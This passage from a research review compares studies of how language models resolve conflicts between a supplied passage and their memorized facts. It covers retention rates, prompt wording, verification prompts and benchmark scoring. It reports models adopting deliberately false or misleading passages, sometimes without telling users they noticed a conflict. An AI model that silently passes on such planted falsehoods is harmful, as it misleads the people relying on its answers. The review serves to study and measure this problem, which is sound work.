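| Qwen3-Base 14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 12% |

The effect is strong in Qwen3-Base 4B and absent from the three largest Qwen3 models. "Base" models have only learned to continue text, while the other Qwen3 models were also trained to follow instructions.

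The flat result for Qwen3 14B is weak evidence about frequency, because the model almost never gave the real capital and frequency had little room to change that. This doesn't explain the other two results. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text learns even rarely mentioned countries well. This is plausible, since Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on 0.3 trillion. They also mention that their word-frequency data may not match Qwen3's training data. Comparing each model's closed-book recall of rare and common capitals would help decide between these explanations.

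### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, lowered Qwen3's retention rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points over the six relations. It raised the rate for Ministral-3's Instruct versions by 20.9 points and lowered it for the Reasoning versions by 5.0 points.

These averages combine increases at some model sizes with decreases at others. On book authors, post-training lowered Qwen3 8B's rate by 59.8 points but raised Qwen3 14B's by 7.2. On capitals, it raised the smallest Ministral-3 model's rate from 30% to 87% in the Instruct version.

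Every model received the same plain-text prompts, without the chat formatting that assistants are trained on. Answers were limited to ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. The results show how post-training changes the completion of plain text and may not apply to the same models in ordinary use.

### Five ways to ask for a capital

Changing the wording of the question had the largest effect in *Memory vs. Context*. The researchers kept the false sentence and tried five endings: the original question, "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For each of 2,000 prompts, they recorded which of the two cities the model gave the higher probability. Only the original or the substitute can be the answer, so the retention rate and the memorization ratio are the same.

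Qwen3 14B never preferred the real capital with the original question, but did so in 71.0% of cases with the plain unfinished sentence and 95.0% with "Of course". Qwen3 32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was only 7 to 16 points for GPT-2, but grew from 23 to 90 points across the Pythia sizes. The abstract gives a maximum gap of 80 points, but the full results reach 95.

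Some of this variation may be reasonable. "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, so the real capital is a natural continuation, even after a false statement. The question form looks more like a reading exercise, where the answer should come from the text. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar when they asked for an answer "in Bob's opinion". The model may be adjusting to the kind of answer each wording seems to call for, in which case no single rate describes how often it answers from memory.

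This also limits the other results. The frequency groups for Qwen3 14B come from the wording under which it almost never used its memory. Under "Of course", the model would give the real capital often enough for a frequency effect to show, if there is one. The researchers do not report the frequency results for each wording.

### What a model cannot retain

A model can have a low retention rate simply because it never learned the original facts, such as who wrote a book. To check for this, the researchers also ran all the ParaConflict prompts without the false sentence, as a no-conflict baseline.

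Recall rose with model size, from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, and from 28% to 64% for Qwen3-Base. The largest Ministral-3 base model reached 78%. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so their zero retention on authors reflects missing knowledge and doesn't show whether they favor the passage over memory. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages.

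Large models' apparent preference for memory probably arises partly because they can recall more facts. The correlation with model size is strongest for relations such as authors and founders (+0.81 each), where small models often couldn't recall the original answer. It is weaker for capitals (+0.48) and languages (+0.43), which most of the models could recall. The study reports recall and retention separately, so it doesn't give the correlation for recalled items alone.

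A second, less informative version of the baseline measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to a random false one. Every model did so at least 50% of the time. Guessing between two options would also give 50%, so the lowest scores are not evidence of knowledge, although the researchers conclude that even small models tend to favor the true answer.

The main studies chose their questions in different ways:

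| Study | Questions used in the conflict test |
|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | Answered correctly from unaltered passages |
| Si and colleagues | Answered correctly closed-book |
| Xie and colleagues | Any closed-book answer, right or wrong, that the model repeats after reading its own supporting text |
| Yu and colleagues | All capitals; on CounterFact, only facts recalled without the false sentence |
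| Su and colleagues | Answered correctly both closed-book and with the true passage |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Answered wrongly closed-book, with a real document that contradicts the answer |
| *Memory vs. Context* | All, with recall reported separately |

The choice of filter can change the retention rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. After a swap, it keeps 120 of those answers and gives the substitute for every other question. With no filter, its retention rate is 12%. The filter from 2021 counts only the questions the model can answer from the original passages. If there are 900 of these, including all 400 it knows, the rate is 13%. A closed-book filter counts only the 400 it knows, so the rate is 30%.

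A closed-book check leaves each model with different questions, and a better model may get fewer and harder ones. On TriviaQA, the check used by Kortukov and colleagues left 2,555 wrong answers for Llama 2 7B and 1,185 for Mixtral. Some models also guess more than others. In the study by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to answer 11.0% of PopQA questions, while Llama 2 7B answered all of them and got 75.9% wrong. The consistency check removed about 4.7% of items for each model, so it did little to correct this difference.

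*MemToC* (2026) is a benchmark for conflicts between a model's memory and the output of a software tool. Each model must first give its best guess without the tool and may not decline. The benchmark then supplies a tool result that is correct, slightly wrong, an error message or missing. It sorts the answers into four groups by whether the guess and the tool result are right. The model should keep its guess when only the guess is right, follow the tool when only the tool is right, return the shared answer when both are right, and point out the conflict and decline when both are wrong.

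This separates helpful corrections from harmful ones, and each item comes in three wordings, which reduces reliance on a single prompt. The remaining problem is that the model isn't told which group an item belongs to. It can distinguish a right guess with a wrong tool result from a wrong guess with a right result only by using some estimate of its own confidence or of the result's plausibility.

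### Coherent passages and unrelated filler

*Memory vs. Context* also tested Xie and colleagues' claim that models follow a contradicting passage because it is coherent. When a coherent paragraph from ParaConflict replaced the single false sentence, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The increase was largest for Qwen3-Base 8B, from 39% to 97%, and among the smallest for GPT-2 medium, from 94% to 95%.

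The paragraphs are about 120 tokens long, so length alone might be responsible. To check this, the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cell biology between the false sentence about a capital and the question. They also tried a version that denied the false capital, for example by saying that the capital of Poland is not London. The table shows how often the Pythia models preferred the named city to the real capital.

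| Pythia size | False sentence | False sentence, then biology | Denial | Denial, then biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| 410M | 89% | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| 1B | 84% | 70% | 68% | 51% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 95% | 27% | 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 93% | 9% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 81% | 23% | 52% |
| 12B | 51% | 62% | 9% | 26% |

In the four largest models, text about plant cells made the false capital more convincing, at least by this measure. But it also made them more likely to choose a city that the prompt had just said was not the capital. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so in 64% of cases, compared with 9% without that text. Much of the effect therefore looks like copying a name from earlier in the prompt. The smallest model chose the named city almost every time, whether the sentence said it was the capital or said it was not.

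Moving the biology filler ahead of the false sentence, so that the false sentence came directly before the question, reduced how often the 2.8-billion-parameter model chose the false city from 93% to 41%. Replacing the biology with true sentences about other countries' capitals also lowered the share of false answers for six of the seven model sizes.

Outside the Pythia models, the biology text had no consistent effect. It raised the share of false answers by 22.8 points for Ministral-3 Reasoning 8B and 16.4 for Qwen3-Base 4B, but lowered it by 28.2 for Qwen3 4B and 38.8 for Ministral-3 Base 3B. Length alone therefore can't explain why the coherent paragraphs worked on every model.

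Repetition might explain why ParaConflict's coherent paragraphs lead models to prefer the false answer. Its paragraph about LeBron James, for example, mentions tennis four times. On capitals, every Pythia model preferred the false city in 85% to 97% of cases when the false sentence appeared twice. With coherent paragraphs, the range was 82% to 94% across the six relations. The researchers tested repetition only on Pythia, so it is unclear whether it would work as well on the newer models.

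The wording of the question may also be a cause. In ParaConflict's published examples, the coherent prompt includes a full question before the sentence to be completed, while the substitution prompt contains only the unfinished sentence. A similar change moved Qwen3 14B's retention rate by 71 points. A fairer comparison would end both prompts with the same question.

### Susceptibility instead of a yes or no

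All these rates count answers, so they record a change only when it is large enough to produce a different one. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed measuring how far the probabilities move. For a question about an entity, let *p<sub>c</sub>*(*a*) be the probability of the answer *a* after a context *c*, and let *m*(*a*) be the average of that probability over all the contexts in the test. They define the persuasion score of the context as

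$$\psi(c) = \sum_a p_c(a)\,\bigl[\log p_c(a) - \log m(a)\bigr]$$

The sum covers all possible answers. A context that leaves the probabilities at their average scores zero. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over the *N* contexts, which the test treats as equally likely:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \psi(c)$$

The susceptibility score is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose a test uses two equally likely sentences about each of three countries, one naming London as the capital and the other Madrid. The model divides its probability between the named city and the real capital, and answers with the more likely one. The named city's probability is twice its average over the two sentences, while the real capital's is the same with either sentence, so the score is the named city's probability times log 2.

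| | City in the sentence | Real capital | Memorization ratio | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Second country | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0.38 |
| Third country | 45% | 55% | 100% | 0.31 |

The first two countries have similar memorization ratios, at the opposite extreme from the third. But the second and third have nearly the same susceptibility score.

Du and colleagues compared memorization ratio with susceptibility on Pythia 6.9B. Questions with a high ratio tended to have low susceptibility, but the susceptibility of those with a low ratio varied widely. Du and colleagues point out that low-ratio questions may include some whose answer the model never knew, and that the ratio doesn't distinguish these from the rest.

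Unlike a memorization ratio, the susceptibility score is also meaningful for invented entities, which have no original answer for the model to retain. The researchers tested 50 real and 50 invented entities for each of 122 relations from YAGO, a knowledge database. With open questions, Pythia 6.9B was significantly less susceptible about real entities than about invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Among real entities, susceptibility was lower when the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Both results fit the frequency effect that Yu and colleagues had found.

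A sentence that pushes a model towards nonsense can score as high as one that the model follows, because the score measures the size of the change in the model's output but not its direction. Du and colleagues also calculated the score from the next token alone, so it can fail to distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

The choice of contexts matters even more. Each entity's score was calculated from 600 sentences, only six of which mentioned it. If the other 594 had no effect on a model's answers, the score could not exceed about 0.07 nats, even if the answers fully followed the six. Any higher score must come partly from sentences about other entities, which a careful reader would disregard.

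## 2025 and 2026: how instructions and tasks decide which source wins

Rewording a question can switch a model from the passage to its memory, as the tests on capital cities showed. From 2025, researchers studied this effect directly by keeping the question and passage fixed, changing the instruction about which source to use, and recording what the model did.

### One conflict in five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) put the same contradictions into five tasks that call for different sources. They started with questions that have two contradictory answers, each supported by its own passage. For example, one passage says many residents of the village of Kodimunai fish for a living, and another says many work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering.

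To find out which of a question's two answers matched a model's memory, the researchers asked the model in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and always rejected the other. The passage supporting the accepted answer served as the control, and the passage supporting the rejected answer served as a plausible contradiction. GPT-4o also wrote an implausible contradiction for each question. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the planet's gravity, and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

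Suppose a model believes that most people in Kodimunai fish, and the passage is about IT and medicine. The correct answer then depends on the task:

| Task | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and medicine |
| Passage only | Use nothing but the passage | IT and medicine |
| Own knowledge | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
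| Both sources | Combine the passage with your knowledge | Both |
| Retrieval | Reflect two contradictory passages | Both |

These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The extraction scores measure word overlap. The other tasks were multiple choice, and their scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
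|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
| Both sources | 84.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The conflict made no difference when the model only had to copy. When a passage explained why its answer was right, the passage-only score rose by 15 points and the own-knowledge score fell by 22. When the model had to combine both sources, it almost never selected both answers.

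OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had difficulty ignoring a passage. On the own-knowledge task, it gave its own answer in 89.2% of cases with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Part of the 55.5-point drop from the agreeing passage to the plausible contradiction may occur because the agreeing passage supplies the expected answer. But GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 38 points more often with the implausible contradiction than with the plausible one, so plausibility probably accounts for at least 38 points of the drop.

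The passage-only results are less stable. In the main test, Mistral-7B scored 65.3% with agreeing passages and 28.5% with plausible contradictions. In a second test, which varied how forcefully the prompt stated the rule, it scored higher with the contradictions under all three wordings. With the neutral wording, it scored 57.5% with contradictions and 44.8% with agreeing passages. Sun and colleagues write that the pattern held in this second test, but for Mistral-7B it held only on the own-knowledge task.

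### An earlier answer or a direct instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to disagree because they tested three different situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model sees only a contradicting document. In the second, the conversation also includes the model's own answer. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

The experiments used 450 PopQA questions, each paired with one false sentence. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer. In the "reminder" condition, the prompt quoted the model's closed-book answer back to it. In the "earlier answer" condition, that answer appeared as the model's previous turn. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions.

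| Model | Closed-book accuracy | False sentence alone | Reminder | Earlier answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 63% |

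These rates include questions that the models could not answer closed-book. With the single false sentence, including them makes little difference for the three most compliant models. Claude could not answer 48% of the questions closed-book. Even if it gave the false answer to all of those, it must have given it to at least 98% of the rest to reach 99.1% overall ((99.1 − 48) / 52). The minimum is about 97% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Gemini.

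For the "earlier answer" condition, the same calculation gives only a wide range. Claude may have followed the sentence on 71% to 100% of its known items, and GPT-5.5 on 74% to 100%. Jeripity Venkata reports known and unknown items separately only for the reminder condition, where Claude followed the false sentence on 93.2% of known items and 95.4% of unknown ones, and Llama on 56.6% and 83.0%.

Models kept their earlier answers more often when the subject was well known. Claude switched to the false answer on 95.3% of questions about the least popular subjects and 71.7% of those about the most popular. GPT-5.5 did so on 94.6% and 71.0%, respectively. The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.

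Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the reminder and the earlier answer to the structure of the conversation alone. But only the version with an earlier answer introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees", and that warning may have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek fell to 53.4%, but it didn't always keep its original answer in the remaining cases, since 25.5% of its replies matched neither answer.

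The direct instruction had the largest effect. The published rates count only replies that matched either the true or the false answer. Among these, all five models always gave the false answer when the prompt said to use only the document. When the prompt said that the document might contain errors and that the models should use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer 6% to 71% of the time. The table shows the lower shares of all replies, 5% to 63%, implied by the paper's breakdown by popularity.

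For Gemini, about half of the replies under this instruction matched neither answer. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the open models, Llama and DeepSeek, are worse at following the instruction. However, Llama had only about half of the correct answers in memory and DeepSeek about two-fifths, so they often had none to give. Gemini had slightly fewer than Llama but rarely gave the passage's answer. The models may therefore differ mainly in what they do when they have no correct answer in memory, with some using the passage's answer and others guessing or declining to answer.

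### FutureBench and the prompt that asks for a check

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested a common safeguard, an instruction to check the passage before using it. The benchmark has 3,629 questions about news events, such as whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length for each question. One supports the true answer (Xavier Becerra), one supports a false answer (Julian Castro), and one contains neither answer.

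FutureBench is only distantly related to the 2021 method. Only 0.9% of its false passages came from replacing an entity with another from a pool, and 2.3% came from changing a number. Gemini wrote the other 96.8% as news-style accounts of the false answer, so those passages are closer to the counter-memory that Xie and colleagues introduced.

The 1,827 older questions cover events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The 1,802 newer questions cover events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. Because an event's date doesn't prove whether a model can recall it, Lai and Huang also asked each model every question closed-book. They suggest adding new events as models change and retesting the old ones separately.

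The main comparison used two prompts. The Baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. The Verify prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, base its answer mainly on it, and decline to answer if the passage failed the check. On the question about Biden's nominee, OpenAI's o4-mini named Becerra under Baseline and Castro under Verify.

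The table shows how often models adopted the false answer on the older events and how often they answered correctly when the passage was true. Each cell gives the Baseline rate, then the Verify rate.

| Model | False answers, all items | Known items | Unknown items | Correct, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 33.1% → 70.4% | 76.4% → 90.3% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 21.9% → 82.3% | 53.8% → 94.9% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
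| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 74.1% → 89.0% | 94.0% → 95.5% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 70.0% → 82.3% | 92.8% → 91.9% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 63.2% → 79.6% | 91.6% → 91.9% | 77.4% → 55.9% |

Under the Verify prompt, which asked for a check, every model accepted more false answers and fewer true ones. False answers increased more on known items, so the models were giving up answers they had produced correctly without a passage. With true passages, they mostly declined to answer. One question was which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini accepted the false "Freedom First Caucus" from one passage but declined to answer from the passage that named the real "America First Caucus".

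Some of this follows from the prompt's rules. Verify lets a model answer from the passage or decline, but not answer from memory. A model that recognized the Castro passage as false could not name Becerra without breaking the rules.

The true passages may also support their answers less clearly than the false ones do, since under Verify, o4-mini accepted 87.0% of the false answers but only 64.2% of the true ones. The automatic checks tested only whether the right names appeared in the text, and Lai and Huang did not have people judge the models' responses.

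### Separating the check from source priority

Verify tells the model both to check and to favour the passage. To separate these instructions, Lai and Huang added two prompts. Passage-first tells the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but doesn't request a check. Soft tells it to weigh both sources and favour its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. They ran all four prompts on the newest 902 questions. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer.

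| Model | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

Giving the passage priority (Passage-first) increased false answers for all five models, by 2 to 15 points. Adding the check (Verify) then reduced them by 2 to 18 points. o4-mini still ended well above Baseline, because the priority rule added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8. For Llama, the check removed more than the priority rule had added.

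Giving the passage priority is also a likely cause of the large increases on the older events, but this comparison can't confirm it because Lai and Huang did not run Passage-first on those events. On the newer events, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions correctly closed-book, so there were few correct memories to override.

Besides the check, Passage-first and Verify differ in what they tell the model to do when a passage is insufficient. Passage-first lets it fall back on its memory, while Verify tells it to decline. That instruction may account for much of the reduction. In 247 cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted a false answer under Baseline but not under Verify. Under Verify, it declined to answer in 243 of these cases and gave the correct answer in the other four.

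Lai and Huang tested o4-mini with two further prompts that ask the model to check the passage and let it answer from memory if the passage fails. The model gave false answers 89.5% and 93.0% of the time, still more than the 82.3% under Baseline. Both prompts tell the model to answer from the passage if it passes the check, and a coherent false passage can pass if the model doesn't know the facts.

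Another prompt, Adversarial-Aware, warns the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and gives the model's own knowledge priority. On the older events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under Verify, and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline, but this was an easy test on items the model already knew, because a true passage agrees with its memory. The prompt would probably do the most harm when a true passage corrects a confident mistake, and the published accuracy with true passages doesn't report those cases separately.

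### What counts as correct

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) rewards the behaviour that FutureBench counts as an error. It has about 4,900 items in three tasks. In the unanswerable task, the passage lacks the answer and the model should say "unknown". In the inconsistent task, documents disagree and the model should say "conflict". The counterfactual task has about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with a passage of invented evidence for a false answer.

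In one counterfactual item, the question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, and the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic". The prompt includes an instruction to use only the information in the passage. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often rely on common sense instead in this task. Ming and colleagues found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful.

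A model that answered "Wood is buoyant" would fail this item but pass under FutureBench's rule, which always treats the real-world answer as correct, even when the prompt tells the model to prefer the passage. The 97% of false answers under Passage-first may therefore show that models almost always followed the instruction. FaithEval's rule suits a test of whether models follow an instruction to use one source, while FutureBench's suits a test of whether users get true answers, so the same behaviour can score well on one and badly on the other.

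FaithEval also scores each item separately, as *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* points out, so a model that always repeats the passage would get full marks on the counterfactual task. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, omits the counterfactual items and uses the 3,900 unanswerable and inconsistent ones, which a model can always answer correctly without stating a falsehood.

Whether it is better to follow passages depends on how often they are right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, express this with a simple formula. They give a system one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. If a share π of passages are right, the expected score of any fixed method is

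$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1 - \pi)\,S(0)$$

where *S*(1) is its score when every passage is right and *S*(0) its score when every passage is wrong. The graph of this formula is a straight line, so a method that gains a lot from right passages can still lose heavily as wrong ones become more common.

Pham Van and Tran's benchmark GRACE pairs each question with right, wrong and incomplete sets of facts from Wikidata. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the passage scored between 64 and 72 per 100 questions with right facts and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. Without any facts, the model was right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6%, for a score of −1.2. A method that scored 68 with right facts and −65 with wrong ones would beat memory alone only if more than about 48% of its passages were right (63.8 / 133).

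Methods that make a model rely more on the passage can cause more errors when the passage is wrong. Pham Van and Tran gave Llama 3.1 8B wrong facts for questions it could answer by itself. It answered wrongly in 19.9% of cases with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD, a variant that corrects more strongly when the passage changes the model's predictions more. But AdaCAD had the best score of any method when the facts were right.

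The strength of AdaCAD's correction depends on how much the two sources disagree, but the amount of disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. With wrong facts, the average strength was 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not. Pham Van and Tran's system instead takes π from the operator and combines it with estimates of how reliable the model's knowledge is. When they supplied the true π, the system beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse. In practice, an operator would have to estimate π, and a poor estimate could reduce that advantage.

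Scoring can also go wrong when another model does the grading. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers against the expected ones. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the expected answer was "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage's advice, which included applying motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check for agreement. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement score with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two people. A grader with this bias would make models look less faithful to false passages than they are.

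### Telling the user about the conflict

FutureBench tells models to output only a final answer, so a model that notices a conflict has no way to mention it. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied whether models disclose a conflict without being asked. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used only questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so all the conflicts were with facts the models knew.

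In a multiple-choice test, each model read a false document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. The questions came from psychology, economics and health, and from two earlier benchmarks, FaithEval and the one by Xie and colleagues. About a third of the justifications flagged the conflict. When models adopted the false answer, they usually gave no sign of having noticed a problem. Some responses, especially from Gemini and Qwen, pointed out the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway.

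Models accepted FaithEval's false answers least often, but Luo and colleagues had removed the instruction to use only the passage. Without that instruction, it is reasonable to reject the claim that wood is magnetic, so the result doesn't mean that the models would do badly on FaithEval itself.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. Some conflicts may have been left out because of the justification's short format. But an experiment by Lai and Huang suggests that asking for an explanation doesn't always help. They took 31 cases where o4-mini had replaced a correct answer with a false one and asked the model to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer again in 27 of them, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

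Luo and colleagues also put false documents into realistic requests. In one, a patient with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around the heart, but the document recommends draining the chest cavity. The user asks for help with either personal study notes (low stakes) or an emergency department's treatment protocol (high stakes). GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the error. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but when it did the task, it was less likely to flag the problem. Only these two models did fewer high-stakes tasks than low-stakes ones, and the stakes had little effect on how often any model flagged a conflict.

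The plausibility of the document mattered more. Models flagged almost all of the documents they had rated as impossible but only about a quarter of those they had rated as true. Users are least likely to notice the errors in the second group. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that has rated a false document as true has no obvious basis for flagging it.

A document's presentation can also matter. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found that a model's answer to the same conflict changed when the prompt gave the source more or less authority. In the realistic requests, Claude Sonnet 5 did fewer tasks as the false document became more formal, while the other models hardly changed.

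Luo and colleagues also gave the models documents built from the correct answers. The models flagged far fewer conflicts in these, but still flagged some. Disclosure rates therefore need to be read alongside false-alarm rates, because a model that warned about every document would have a perfect disclosure rate.

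## Memorized-answer rates compared across model generations

Published rates of memorized answers range from under 1% to over 60%. They show no steady trend from older models to newer ones because researchers changed the passages, questions, instructions and scoring along with the models. In the few comparisons that keep the test fixed, newer open models follow swapped passages somewhat more often than older ones, but some of the stronger models are more likely to reject the false science claims in FaithEval.

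### One figure from each study

The table has one result from each main study. "Wrong source" is the side of the conflict that was wrong, either the passage or the model's memory, and "Memory check" is the rule for choosing questions.

| Year | Model and study | Passage | Wrong source | Memory check | Instruction | Measure and rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | T5, on its training questions (Longpre and colleagues) | Swapped | Passage | None; right with original passage | None; fine-tuned | Memorization ratio, 30% |
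| 2022 | FiD (Chen and colleagues) | 100 retrieved, answer swapped | Passage | None; right with original passages | None; fine-tuned | Memorization ratio, 3.6% |
| 2022 | GPT-3 (Si and colleagues) | Swapped | Passage | Right closed-book | 16 swapped examples | Memorization ratio, 5% |
| 2023 | text-davinci-003 (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) | Swapped | Passage | Right closed-book | None | Memorization ratio, 35% |
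| 2023 | GPT-4 (Xie and colleagues) | Two generated | Either | Any stable closed-book answer | Use passages and own knowledge | Memorization ratio, 8.9% |
| 2023 | Pythia 1.4B (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick) | One false sentence | Passage | None | None | Retention rate, 43% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B (Su and colleagues) | Generated | Passage | Right closed-book and with true passage | Use passage and own knowledge | Memorization ratio, 9.5% |
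| 2024 | Llama 2 7B (Kortukov and colleagues) | Real | Memory | Wrong closed-book | Best of 30 | Retention rate, 1.6% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Wu and colleagues) | Real, answer altered | Passage | Right closed-book | Same prompt as for true passages | Retention rate, 58.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (Sun and colleagues) | Plausible contradiction | Either | Always accepts the same answer | Ignore the passage | Own answer, 33.7% |
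| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Jeripity Venkata) | One false sentence | Passage | None | None | Passage's answer, 99.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 (Lai and Huang) | Generated | Passage | Right closed-book | Give the answer you believe | Passage's answer, 33.1% |
| 2026 | Qwen3 14B (*Memory vs. Context*) | One false sentence | Passage | None | None | Retention rate, 1% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 count answers that follow the passage, so a high number means little use of memory. Claude gave its own answer in at most 0.9% of cases and GPT-5.1 in at most 66.9%. This gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models because their tests differed. Claude saw a bare false sentence before each question, including questions it couldn't answer by itself. The 66.9% figure for GPT-5.1 covers only items it knew, with a prompt instructing it to trust its own belief.

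A single model's memorized-answer rate can also span much of the range. Changing only the prompt moved text-davinci-003's rate between 3% and 53%, and Qwen3 14B's between 0% and 95%.

The newest models with published measurements are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Luo and colleagues tested in November 2026 on questions that all five could answer. The models adopted the document's false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their remembered answers most often, while Gemini was closer to the two open models. Luo and colleagues did not compare successive models of the same family, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

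### Converting one measure into another

Converting the rates to a common measure removes one of these differences. Averaged over six datasets, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases in the test by Kortukov and colleagues and switched to the correct one in 77.0%. Treating these as the original and substitute answers gives a rough equivalent of the memorization ratio:

$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 77.0} = 2.0\%$$

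Llama 2's ratio of 2.0% leaves out the 21.3% of answers that changed from one error to another, thirteen times as many as the model kept. The ratio also varies by dataset, from 0.4% on SQuAD to 4.1% on TriviaQA. It isn't comparable to T5's 30%, because the two tests measured different things. Llama 2's remembered answers were all wrong and the passages gave correct ones, whereas T5's were usually correct and the passages gave false ones.

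Several other studies also published enough to calculate all the measures:

| Test | Memory's answer | Passage's answer | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, training questions | 20% | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| FiD, 100 passages | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3, worked examples | 4.5% | 85.4% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B, false capitals | 43% | 26% | 31% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, true documents | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% | 2.0% |
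| Claude 3 Opus, false passages | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus, true passages | 4.2% | 90.1% | 5.7% | 4.5% |

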